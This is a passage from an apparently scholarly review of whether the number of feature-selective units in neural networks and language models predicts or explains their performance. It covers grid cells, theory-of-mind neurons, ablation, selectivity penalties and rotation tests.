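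| Synthetic images with natural statistics | 39.9° | 0.062 | 84.4% | 65.9% |
| Computer-generated patterns (Shaders) | 58.3° | 0.052 | 82.9% | 59.6% |

Separating the two quantities requires neither labels nor photographs. Training on abstract computer-generated patterns produced the largest angle, while a network trained on photographs with shuffled labels did worse than an untrained one.

The angle's correlation with performance in the table also depends heavily on how performance is measured. Across the ten rows, the correlation is practically zero (−0.01) for accuracy on conflict trials but 0.82 for the average of the last two columns. The noise-trained network accounts for much of the difference. It has the highest conflict accuracy but does little better than chance when the cues agree, as one would expect if its readout favours the picture with fewer white dots. Cho and colleagues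 say the source of this exception is unclear, and note that the network's readouts of number and proportion were no better than always giving the middle answer.

Even 0.82 is only suggestive, because it is based on just ten averages, all from one architecture. Counting the number units for each of the ten kinds of training would allow a direct comparison of how well the count and the angle predict performance.

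### Grid-like units and path integration

The largest comparison of networks concerns grid cells, which neuroscientists associate with path integration, meaning tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Several papers had reported that networks trained on path integration develop grid-like units. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how often that happens.

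Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 recurrent networks with different architectures, activation functions and training targets. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to estimate its position. The researchers considered the task solved if the average error was below 10 centimetres. They used a lenient test for grid cells, counting a network as possibly having them if even one unit's activity map scored above 0.8 for the sixfold symmetry of a triangular lattice.

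Most of the networks solved the task, but few had even one grid-like unit. Whether these units appeared depended on the form in which the network was trained to output its position. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop grid cells, and neither did networks trained to output the activity of simulated place cells with plain bell-shaped fields. Grid-like units appeared when each field had a ring of suppression around it, which real place cells do not have, but they did so reliably only when the ring was defined by one formula, the difference of softmaxes.

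When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells several fields of varying sizes, as real place cells have, the networks estimated position just as accurately but had no grid-like units. The number of grid-like units could therefore fall to zero with no loss of performance.

The word "few" depends on which networks Schaeffer and colleagues chose to train. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, which should have made grid cells more common in their sample. Although they measured position errors and grid scores in detail, the comparison of "most" with "few" uses only two yes-or-no criteria, whether a network solved the task and whether it had at least one grid-like unit. This shows that networks can solve the task without such units, but it provides little evidence about whether, among networks that have them, those with more are more accurate.

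In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argue that path-integrating networks develop hexagonal grid cells if their activations cannot be negative. In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), a direct reply to the large comparison, they argue that grid cells appear robustly in all the cases where their theory predicts them and in no others.

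Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answer that the theory predicts grids when the target's spatial pattern has most of its power at a suitable frequency, whether or not the network integrates a path. Simple networks that receive no velocity input can develop grid-like units when trained on such targets. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that, even with targets that met the theory's condition, networks developed grids only occasionally, and identical settings could produce grids with one random seed but not with two others.

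The two groups agree that the target matters but disagree about how robust grid units are. On either account, the original finding that most networks integrated paths without grid units still holds.

A different defence comes from normative theory, in which researchers ask when grid cells would be the best solution. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in their review of this work, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, point out that grid cells come in modules, sets of cells whose lattices are shifted copies of one another. A simplified example shows why this is useful. Suppose that along a corridor one module repeats every 3 steps, another every 4 and a third every 5. The three modules need 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 cells, and their combined activity distinguishes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 positions. Twelve place cells with one field each would distinguish only 12. Updating the encoded position is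 also easy, because a step forward moves the activity in every module along by one cell.

The advantage disappears when cells are plentiful. Dorrell and Whittington report that place cells are optimal if there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, whether or not the network path-integrates. Several modules of grid cells become optimal only when neurons are scarce, the network must path-integrate, and position can be decoded nonlinearly. This may explain why so few of the 11,000 networks had grid units. In the sweep of target widths, Schaeffer and colleagues used networks with 1,024 hidden units, while an arena 2.2 metres wide contains only 484 (22 × 22) squares of 10 centimetres. If these theories are right, a larger and more capable network might have fewer grid units, because it has enough neurons to use a simpler code.

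Dorrell and Whittington also argue that needing finely tuned settings doesn't rule out a model, since the brain could use those settings. They consider the unrealistic place-cell targets a more serious problem. They cite two studies of networks that developed grid units but could path-integrate without them, because units with striped maps performed the path integration.

The relationship between selective units and performance may be different in animals. In their review, Dorrell and Whittington describe an experiment in which removing certain glutamate receptors disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact and impaired path integration. They conclude that grid cells serve path integration, but eLife, in its assessment published with the review, says the evidence is not yet as definitive as the framing sometimes suggests.

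### Theory-of-mind units in language models

Evidence that the number of selective units predicts performance comes from language models. In *Unveiling Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), Jamali, Williams and Cai looked for units that respond to other people's beliefs. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else thinks, including when they are wrong. In a typical test story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and someone moves them to a shelf. Her belief about where they are is now false, but it would be true if she had watched the move.

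Jamali and colleagues compared units' responses to true-belief and false-belief stories. They report that language models that perform better have more selective units, and that this relationship depends on model size.

The dependence on size is a reason for caution. Larger models have more units to test and usually do better on most questions, including those about theory of mind. A sample made up mainly of small models that fail and large ones that succeed has some of the weakness of a comparison between two networks, however many models it includes. Comparing models of the same size that differ in their theory-of-mind scores would be a stronger test.

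True-belief and false-belief stories also differ in wording and the order of events, so a unit might respond to a phrase such as "while she was out" instead of to the belief. Testing the same units on reworded stories would help rule this out. Researchers could also count units selective for something unrelated, such as whether a story is in the past or present tense. If that count predicted theory-of-mind scores equally well, the original relation would probably reflect general ability.

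### When the number rises and the share falls

"More selective units" can mean a larger number or a larger share, and the two can change in opposite directions as networks grow. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured both for "Rosetta neurons", which are neurons that recur in independently trained models.

To find them in language models, Dravid and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of text through two models of similar size and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. A pair counts as a match if each neuron is the other's closest counterpart. They repeated this for models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and did something similar for vision models. In both cases, the number of recurring neurons R followed a power law in the total number of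 neurons x:

R = c·x^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The share of neurons that recur is R/x = c·x^(α−1), so it shrinks as x grows whenever α is below 1.

The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a factor of 50. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of recurring neurons grows by a factor of 50^0.6, or about 10, while their share of all neurons falls by a factor of 50^0.4, or about 5. Larger models usually perform better, so a researcher comparing these models would probably find that performance rises with the number of recurring neurons and falls as their share rises.

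Untrained networks produced very few matches, and their number didn't rise systematically with size, so the growth isn't just a by-product of having more neurons to match. Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as a competition between features for a limited number of neurons. As a model grows, more of the important features get a neuron largely to themselves, and such neurons are likely to recur in other models. But the model also represents a growing number of less important features, which share neurons in ways that differ between models.

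A neuron that recurs across models need not be selective for a feature that a researcher has chosen. The matching procedure uses no labels, so two neurons can match without anyone knowing what they respond to, and a neuron selective for number might have no close counterpart in the other model. Dravid and colleagues find that recurring neurons become more selective as models grow, but this describes their general selectivity, not how many respond to number or to beliefs.

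Researchers could use the same range of models to test whether the number of units selective for a chosen feature follows a similar power law, which remains an open question. They would need to report both the number and the share of selective units in each model, and check whether either predicts performance on the relevant task better than the total number of neurons does.

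## Whether networks depend on the units that are counted

Even if networks with more selective units reliably performed better, they might not be using those units. To find out, a researcher has to change the units and see whether the network's behaviour changes. These experiments address three questions whose answers are easy to confuse.

| Question | Intervention | Result that would support "yes" |
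|---|---|---|
| Does the trained network use these units? | Change their activations and leave every weight fixed | Performance falls more than after the same change to comparable units |
| Did the network need to learn selective units? | Train new networks with a penalty on selectivity | The new networks perform worse |
| Does the feature's name describe what the units do? | Change the units and test the network on many tasks | Tasks that involve the feature suffer and other tasks do not |

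A network may rely heavily on its selective units even though another network could learn the task just as well without any. Removing a network's "number units" may make it worse at counting but also at everything else, in which case the name describes their role too narrowly.

### Removing units one at a time

In 2018 Morcos and colleagues removed single units from trained networks and found that units highly selective for one class were no more important than units without a clear preference, and perhaps less important. Networks with more selective units did no better on new data, and sometimes did worse.

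Leavitt and Morcos recount that Amjad and colleagues confirmed this result for single units in the same year, but when they removed many units together, the results suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Redundancy could explain the difference. Suppose units A and B are both at 1 when a picture shows a cat and at 0 otherwise, and the network answers "cat" if A + B exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit leaves the sum at 1 for cats, so accuracy stays the same, but removing both makes the network miss every cat. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the network needs at least one of them to recognize cats.

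Any unit can have duplicates, so redundancy would explain why selective units look less important than other units only if selective units had more duplicates.

Zhou and colleagues, also in 2018, measured accuracy for each class separately. They found that removing a class-selective unit lowered accuracy for particular classes, but often raised it for others enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. For example, if there are 100 equally common classes, and removing a unit lowers accuracy on one by 20 percentage points and raises it on each of the other 99 by 0.2 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.002 points.

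When a unit was removed, the class whose accuracy fell was not always the unit's preferred class. The drop in accuracy is evidence that the network uses the units, but the mismatch suggests that a unit's preferred class can be a poor description of what it does.

### When removing a selective unit helps

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, studied both single units and larger groups in AlexNet and a deeper image classifier, VGG-19. They removed each of the 4,096 units in AlexNet's sixth layer, then did the same for three other layers of that size. After each removal, they measured the change in the loss, which rises when the network gives the correct class a lower probability.

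Removing a unit usually did slight harm. In AlexNet's sixth layer, removal raised the loss by a median of 0.053%. But the more selective the unit, the less harm its removal tended to do, with a correlation of −0.43 between the class selectivity index and the change in loss. For 597 units with above-average selectivity, removal lowered the loss. The correlation was much weaker in the seventh layer, at −0.09.

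Kanda and colleagues then split the loss for those 597 units by class. Removing a unit typically raised the loss for its preferred class and lowered it for the others. The units therefore did help the network recognise their own classes. Each class makes up only one in a thousand test images, so tiny improvements on the other classes can outweigh the damage to one class.

"Non-selective" is also a relative term here. Kanda and colleagues divided the units at the median index, which was 0.90 in this layer, and their example of a non-selective unit scored 0.71. Many of the units they called non-selective would count as selective in other studies.

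The correlation may partly reflect how often the units are active. A unit that stays at zero for most images tends to have a high index, and removing it cannot affect the images for which it was already at zero. Removing a unit that responds to most images can affect many more of them. Comparing units that are active for the same share of images would separate the effect of selectivity from that of activity.

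Kanda and colleagues also removed most of the layer at once, leaving 1,000 units with different proportions of selective and less selective ones. Accuracy was highest when the remaining units included both. The title's claim that deleting selective units improves classification holds only for removing certain units one at a time. The test images were also unusually easy, since they were the five in each class that the networks had handled best.

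These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The same selective unit can help the network recognize its own class, slightly interfere with recognizing other classes, and have a duplicate that compensates when it is removed. Whether the unit looks important depends on how many units the researcher removes and which images they use to measure the damage.

In their review, Leavitt and Morcos contrast two 2019 studies of language networks. Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features harmed performance more than removing less selective ones. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the well-known "sentiment neuron" and found little effect on how well the network detected sentiment. If other units also carry information about sentiment, the network may not need even a very selective unit.

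### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation disturbs a network whose other weights developed while the unit was present. It can't show whether the network needed to learn a selective unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing what the networks were trained to do. They added a term to the loss that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × (mean class selectivity)

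A negative α penalizes selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. They averaged the class selectivity index within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units would not dominate. They left out the output layer, whose units must be class-selective for the network to classify inputs.

They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR10, which has ten classes. At each setting, they trained 20 networks from different random starting weights.

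| Network | Change in mean selectivity | Change in accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | Reduced by a factor of about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20 | Reduced by a factor of about 20 | Down by about 2% |
| VGG16 | Reduced by a factor of 5 | Down by 0.5% |
| VGG16 | Reduced by a factor of 10 | Down by about 1% |

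Raising selectivity harmed accuracy much more than lowering it did. ResNet18's accuracy fell even at the smallest reward Leavitt and Morcos tried, and dropped to about 25% when α reached 5. When the magnitude of α was 2, networks penalised for selectivity were 6% more accurate than those rewarded for it.

This is good evidence that image classifiers don't need as much class selectivity as they normally learn. It also comes close to the comparison needed to relate counts to performance, because it covers many networks of the same design and deliberately varies their selectivity. In ResNet18, accuracy first rose and then fell as selectivity decreased, so over most of the range, greater selectivity did not mean better performance.

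A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums of activations with the highest class selectivity. As the penalty grew, the highest selectivity they could find also fell, so the networks had not moved all of it into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, this maximum hardly changed with the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being close to the output may protect these layers. A network has to separate the classes somewhere before its output, and the penalty evidently left enough information to do so.

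The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary ResNet18 doesn't use its selective units. A network trained under the penalty learns a different solution from the start, whereas one trained normally may have come to rely on selective units, even though it could have learned the task without them. Removing those units could still badly hurt its performance.

The penalty also acts on an average, so a network with a mean index of 0.12 could still contain a few very selective units that it depends on. Extra terms in the loss can affect accuracy for other reasons, such as by discouraging a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training images. Training comparison networks with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property of the activations would help show how much of the two-point gain came from lower selectivity. The results cover only convolutional networks that classify images, and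 class selectivity is only one kind of selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units highly selective for the orientation of edges did more damage than removing less selective ones.

### Less selective units in navigation networks

Selective units may also look unimportant because the researcher examines an output that does not depend on them. In *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses*, Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016) trained a recurrent network of 256 units to navigate. The network received noisy information about a simulated rat's movement, and information about a wall only when the rat touched it. In one version of the task, two output units reported the rat's position, and 100 others identified which of 100 familiar enclosures it was in.

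The more spatially selective hidden units had weaker connections to the outputs that identified the enclosure. One would expect this even if place-like units mattered to the network, because knowing exactly where the rat is within an enclosure is of limited help in identifying the enclosure. Kanitscheider and Fiete compare some of the less selective units to "context cells", which respond to the animal's surroundings as a whole. They do not report how selectivity correlated with connection strength for the two position outputs, where spatially selective units would be more likely to contribute.

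Connection strength is also an imperfect measure of a unit's effect. A unit that varies between 0 and 10 and has an output weight of 0.1 can change the output by 1, while one that varies between 0 and 0.5 and has an output weight of 1 can change it by only 0.5. In a recurrent network, a unit can also affect the output later through other units, even if its own output weight is zero.

Simulated lesions test the units' contribution to position more directly. Researchers deleted grid units, border units, or "heterogeneous" units, whose activity maps fit neither type, from a network trained to path-integrate. The network also closely predicts recordings from the entorhinal cortex, the brain area that contains grid cells. The deletions did little harm to the network's performance, and the type of unit deleted made very little difference.

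The result counts against the idea that path integration in this network depends mainly on the units with recognisable maps. But none of the deletions does much damage, so we would expect the differences between them to be small. Deleting enough units to make the network fail would better test whether losing grid units harms it less than losing heterogeneous ones.

### Task-specific neurons in large language models

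The best recent evidence that small groups of neurons are specialised comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues' *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested six language models, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

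Every task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" needs to continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". For each neuron, Han and colleagues calculated

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would shift the model's preference between the two answers. The score therefore estimates how much that preference would change if the neuron took its value from the other question. This method, called attribution patching, is much faster than replacing each neuron's activation in turn. For every task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, or about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons depending on the model.

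They then took the neurons chosen for one task and, while the model did another, replaced each neuron's activation with the value it would have had on the alternative version of the second task. For example, they might choose neurons using sums written in words and test the model on the output of a computer program.

On average across the models, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The last two columns below show the drops in accuracy across domains in each direction.

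| Domain | Damage to its own tasks | Damage its neurons do to other domains | Damage other domains' neurons do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Changing the "language neurons" harms language tasks and spares arithmetic, while changing the neurons for formal reasoning harms arithmetic and largely spares language. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it is evidence that the two kinds of task depend on partly different neurons. If language tasks were just more fragile, that could explain the first result but not the second. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between damage within and across domains was not statistically significant in either direction.

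### Why the result says little about tuning

Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, calculated by multiplying the difference in a neuron's activation between the original question and an alternative by its gradient. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 4 on the original question and 1 on the alternative, but a gradient of only 0.01. Its score is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. Neuron B's activations are 1.2 and 1.0, and its gradient is 5, so its score is 0.2 × 5 = 1. Neuron B scores higher even though neuron A's activation differs much more between the two questions. In the small adding network that Geiger and colleagues constructed, the idle units that tracked i + j and k perfectly would both score zero because their output weights are zero.

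The damage is therefore largely what one would expect from how Han and colleagues chose the neurons, at least on tasks similar to the one they used to choose them. The new finding is that the damage extends to other tasks in the same domain but mostly not beyond it. This shows that language models contain neurons with specialised effects, but not that a neuron's tuning is a good guide to whether the model depends on it. To test that, researchers could choose neurons by the activation difference alone and measure the damage from changing them.

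Han and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues selected neurons that responded more strongly in a language condition than in a control condition. They found that language tasks depended on these neurons, but got mixed results when they extended the method to reasoning.

The "largely distinct" sets of neurons still overlap more than chance would predict. The sets for two tasks in different domains overlapped by 3.0% on average, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets of 0.1% of the neurons would overlap by only about 0.05%. Some of the excess arises because the important neurons for all the reasoning domains are concentrated in the same middle and later layers, but some may come from neurons that many tasks use. Within a domain, the overlap was 12.9%, which means that two tasks shared roughly 23% of their chosen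 neurons. The domains therefore don't seem to have completely separate modules, and tasks within a domain don't seem to rely on a single set of neurons.

The size of the contrast depends on the cut-off. When Han and colleagues used the top 5% of neurons in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, damage was 43.0 points within domains and about 16.6 points across them. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain damage was 2.6, down from about 9 at the original cut-off.

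Tasks within a domain also resemble one another in wording and format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, so some of their shared neurons may respond to the template rather than to physics. Han and colleagues found that the overlap in neurons between tasks matched the four domains better than several measures of text similarity did, but they did not make this comparison for the damage caused by changing neurons. Since some social tasks use a similar template, researchers could check whether changing the physical neurons harms performance on those tasks more than on the other social tasks.

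Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that fails at most of the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from reasoning, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. They take this as evidence that the modules depend on the model's ability to do the tasks. However, the smallest GPT-2 has only about 37,000 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is about 37 neurons, which makes its overlaps much noisier than those of the large models.

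### What to put in place of a unit's activation

Setting a unit to zero may give the rest of the network a value it has never received. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for faces and 8 for everything else. Setting it to zero removes the information about faces, but it also lowers the activation by at least 8 for every picture. The network may then fail on all kinds of pictures for reasons unrelated to faces. Replacing the activation with its average, say 9, removes the same information but changes the activation by only 1.

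In networks with ReLUs, a very selective unit normally outputs zero for most inputs, but zero may be highly unusual for a unit that is nearly always active. Setting units to zero to test their importance can therefore make less selective units look more important than they are.

Han and colleagues avoid this by using activations from the alternative question, which are values the neuron would naturally take. But these values push the model toward the wrong answer. The next table shows how much this affects Qwen2.5-32B, measured as the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on tasks from the same domain.

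| Domain | Value from the alternative question | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With all three methods, the damage was still greater within domains than across them. But the first column measures how far performance falls when these neurons carry false information, while the other two are closer to measuring how well the model performs without them. It still performs fairly well by that standard, since removing the neurons for one physical task lowers performance on other physical tasks by two to four points. A claim that a model *depends* on certain neurons should rest mainly on these smaller figures.

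### Theory-of-mind units chosen by their responses

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, chose units by their responses, adapting a method that neuroscientists use to find brain areas involved in a task. They gave 20 language models stories that require reasoning about someone's mental state, along with control stories that do not. One control describes an out-of-date bus schedule, which is inaccurate much as a false belief is, but is not a mental state.

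For each unit, Tsvilodub and colleagues used a t-test to compare activations on the two kinds of story. They selected units with a significant difference, up to 1% of the total, and set them to zero. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units whose activations differed least between the stories. They repeated this with eight ways of selecting the units.

Removing the selected units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on the scale of the study's statistical model. This was only 0.06 more than in the control, which removed the least selective units. The control must therefore have lowered performance by about 0.19, roughly three-quarters as much. If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for this kind of model, a difference of 0.06 is about one and a half percentage points for a language model with 60% accuracy.

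The advantage over the control removal was statistically credible overall, but it came mainly from units selected with stories about false beliefs and economic games. Units selected with stories about what a speaker means did not show the predicted effect, a result that Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling.

They also tested whether the units do something narrower than general language processing. Performance on two general language benchmarks fell by an estimated 0.13, but the fall was not statistically credible, as the uncertainty ranged from a gain of 0.10 to a loss of 0.35. They could not establish that performance fell more on tasks about implied meaning, which they expected to rely on theory of mind, than on the general language benchmarks.

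The name "theory-of-mind units" is also questionable because of results on entity tracking, a task in which a model has to keep track of things as a text describes changes to them. In the models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested, removing the selected units harmed entity tracking about as much as theory of mind. This is perhaps unsurprising, because to work out where Tom will look for his keys, a model has to remember where he left them and where Mia moved them, whether or not it represents Tom's belief. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and tasks about implied meaning may share mechanisms for tracking entities.

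Researchers who tested only social tasks after removing the units would have seen scores fall and attributed the fall to damaged theory of mind. Testing theory of mind with stories in which nothing moves, and entity tracking with texts that contain no people, would help to separate the two abilities. If removing the same units still harmed both, a broader name would fit the units better.

Control units that hardly distinguish the stories may also differ from the selected units in how large their activations usually are. Zeroing a unit with large activations changes the network more, so a fairer control would match the two groups for average activation and layer.

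### Backup units and refitted readouts

When a researcher removes a unit, the network can also keep working because other units change their activity. Suppose unit A has activation *x*, where *x* is the number of dots in a picture. Unit B, in the next layer, has activation max(0, x − A), and the output is A + B. In the intact network, B is always zero, so the output equals A. If the researcher sets A to zero, B rises to *x* and the output stays the same.

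This differs from ordinary redundancy, because B carries no information about number until A is gone. A researcher measuring selectivity would count A and dismiss B as inactive. Removing either one alone would have no effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use A. Recording the other units during the ablation would reveal the change in B. The researcher could also remove A while holding B at its normal value of zero, which would make the output fall to zero.

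Refitting a readout after the removal, as Luo and colleagues did with their spatial decoders, creates a similar problem because the researcher's refitting can compensate for the missing units. Kanitscheider and Fiete showed how much a new readout can achieve even without a lesion. They took a network trained only to track position in unfamiliar enclosures, froze its input and recurrent weights, and trained new output weights to identify which of 100 enclosures the rat was in. Accuracy late in each trial was close to 85%, compared with 1% for guessing. The hidden units carried the information needed to identify the enclosure, although the original network had never had to do so.

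After a lesion, testing both the old readout and a refitted one would be more informative than testing either alone. If accuracy drops sharply with the old readout and recovers with the refitted one, the old readout relied on the removed units, but other units carried the same information in a form that the old readout was not fitted to use.

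## Single-unit and population analyses of the same network

Researchers who remove selected units from a network assume that single units are the parts worth removing. But they can also describe the same activations using axes other than the units, and changing the axes can change the number of selective units without changing what the network does.

### Rotating a layer

Suppose two units carry two features separately, with h₁ = a and h₂ = b. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units:

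- r₁ = (a + b)/√2
- r₂ = (a − b)/√2

Both units are now mixed, so no pure units are left, but a linear readout loses nothing. Take one that computes 2a + b. On the original units its weights are 2 and 1. On the rotated units they become 3/√2 and 1/√2, or about 2.12 and 0.71. If a = 1 and b = 3, the rotated units have activations of 2.83 and −1.41, and the readout gives 6 − 1 = 5, exactly as before. The same is true of every input and every linear readout. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the readout's weights and Q a rotation, then

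(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h

This works only if nothing acts on the units one by one between the rotation and the readout, as a ReLU would. For a = 1 and b = 3, the rotated units are at 2.83 and −1.41, and a ReLU changes the second to 0. For a = 2 and b = 2, the rotated units are already at 2.83 and 0. No readout can then tell these two inputs apart, although 2a + b should be 5 for the first and 6 for the second. The ReLU would not have changed the original units, because all their activations were positive.

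Rotating a layer's activations after its nonlinearity does not change a network's output if the next layer's weights undo the rotation. Two networks can therefore behave identically but have completely different counts of selective units. However, the rotated layer may contain negative activations, which ReLUs never output, so training would not normally produce such a layer.

### The rotation test in Network Dissection

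In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took the 256 filters in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes and counted the distinct concepts for which at least one filter passed their overlap test. (Three bus detectors count as one concept.) They then applied a random rotation, which turned each filter into a mixture of all 256, and counted again.

Randomly rotating the representation reduced the number of concepts matched by single units by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell further as the rotation increased. If meaningful directions were equally common everywhere in the space, a random rotation would have replaced some concepts with others and left the total about the same. Bau and colleagues had taken this even distribution as their default assumption because an earlier study had found single units no more interpretable than random combinations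 of them.

The first paper argued that the rotated layer must be just as good for classification, since the next layer can begin by rotating everything back. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from a rotated layer. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier with 50.3% accuracy, then reinitialised and retrained the top three layers. Accuracy reached 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

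The test partly supports both sides of the dispute. The rotation removed most of the count without losing any information, so the count doesn't measure how much information the layer holds. But the trained filters matched nameable concepts far more often than random directions do, so the original axes were not arbitrary.

The number of concept detectors can also fall without a deliberate rotation. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations during training, than in the ordinary version, although accuracy was similar (50.5% and about 50.0%, respectively). They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. Tripling the number of filters in the fifth layer produced many more detectors with about the same accuracy.

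Across networks trained for different purposes, Zhou and colleagues found a positive correlation between the number of object detectors and how well a classifier fitted to the layer performed on new datasets. But the networks trained with human labels tended to score higher on both measures than those trained without them, so the type of training could account for much of the correlation.

### Three ways to divide a layer

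If selective units can disappear under a rotation, a rotation might also reveal specialised parts in a network that seems to have none. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such parts. They apply a map Q to a layer's activations and divide the resulting coordinates into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. They use three kinds of map:

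- A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of units.
- An orthogonal map rotates the space, so each block is a subspace, and the subspaces are at right angles.
- An invertible map can also stretch and shear the space, so the subspaces can meet at other angles.

Each kind includes the one before it as a special case. Cho and colleagues had already looked for subspaces for number and proportion, but located them by how the activations varied. Saha and colleagues instead fit the map so that each block is good at its own function.

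The shearing matters when two functions use directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose a network has to report motion *m* and colour *c*, and its two units are

- h₁ = m + 0.8c
- h₂ = 0.6c

The network computes motion as h₁ − (4/3)h₂ and colour as (5/3)h₂. Removing h₂ eliminates colour, as intended, but also changes the motion report from *m* to *m* + 0.8*c*. No rotation avoids this kind of side effect for both functions. An invertible map can avoid it by using the two outputs as its new coordinates. Setting the colour coordinate to zero and mapping back gives h₁ = *m* and h₂ = 0, which leaves the motion report at *m*.

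To measure how well a division works, Saha and colleagues remove each block in turn. Let S₁ and S₂ be the drops in accuracy on tasks 1 and 2 when they remove that task's own block, and C₁ and C₂ the drops when they remove the other task's block. Their double dissociation index is

max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

The index is the smaller of the two intended effects minus the larger of the two side effects, so one strong effect can't make up for a weak one.

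### Removing subspaces from recurrent networks

The main test used recurrent networks of 256 units, with each network trained on 11 cognitive tasks. Some networks had softplus units, whose activation function is a smooth version of ReLU, and others had tanh units, whose activations range from −1 to 1. Both kinds exceeded 95% accuracy on every task.

Saha and colleagues concentrated on two tasks with nothing obvious in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. For each unit they computed

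(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

where V_A and V_B are the variances of the unit's activity across trials of each task. They called a unit specialised if the result was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its variance on one task was more than three times its variance on the other. By this test 74% of the softplus units were specialised, compared with 30% of the tanh units.

They then removed each block at every time step while the network performed the tasks.

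| How they divided the layer | Index, softplus network | Index, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by relative variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation they could find | Between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, the unit count and the removals agree. In the tanh network, removing units chosen by the same measure used for the count damaged the other task so much that the index was zero. Yet about 77 of its 256 units (30%) were specialised, which could reasonably be called a substantial number from the count alone. The tanh network does have parts that serve one task much more than the other, but they are subspaces that are not aligned with individual units.

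Every orthogonal map is invertible, so the best index for invertible maps can't be lower than the best for orthogonal ones. In the softplus network, however, the index fell from 0.73 with orthogonal maps to 0.70 with invertible ones, which shows that the fitting procedure does not always find the best map. The low figures for units in the tanh network could also be underestimates, although a better search would have to raise the index far above 0.08 to change the conclusion.

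Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on a task in which a cue determines whether the network should report the motion or the colour of a stimulus. On this task, even rotations gave an index close to zero, and only invertible maps worked. The next table shows average accuracy after removing each part.

| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
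| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

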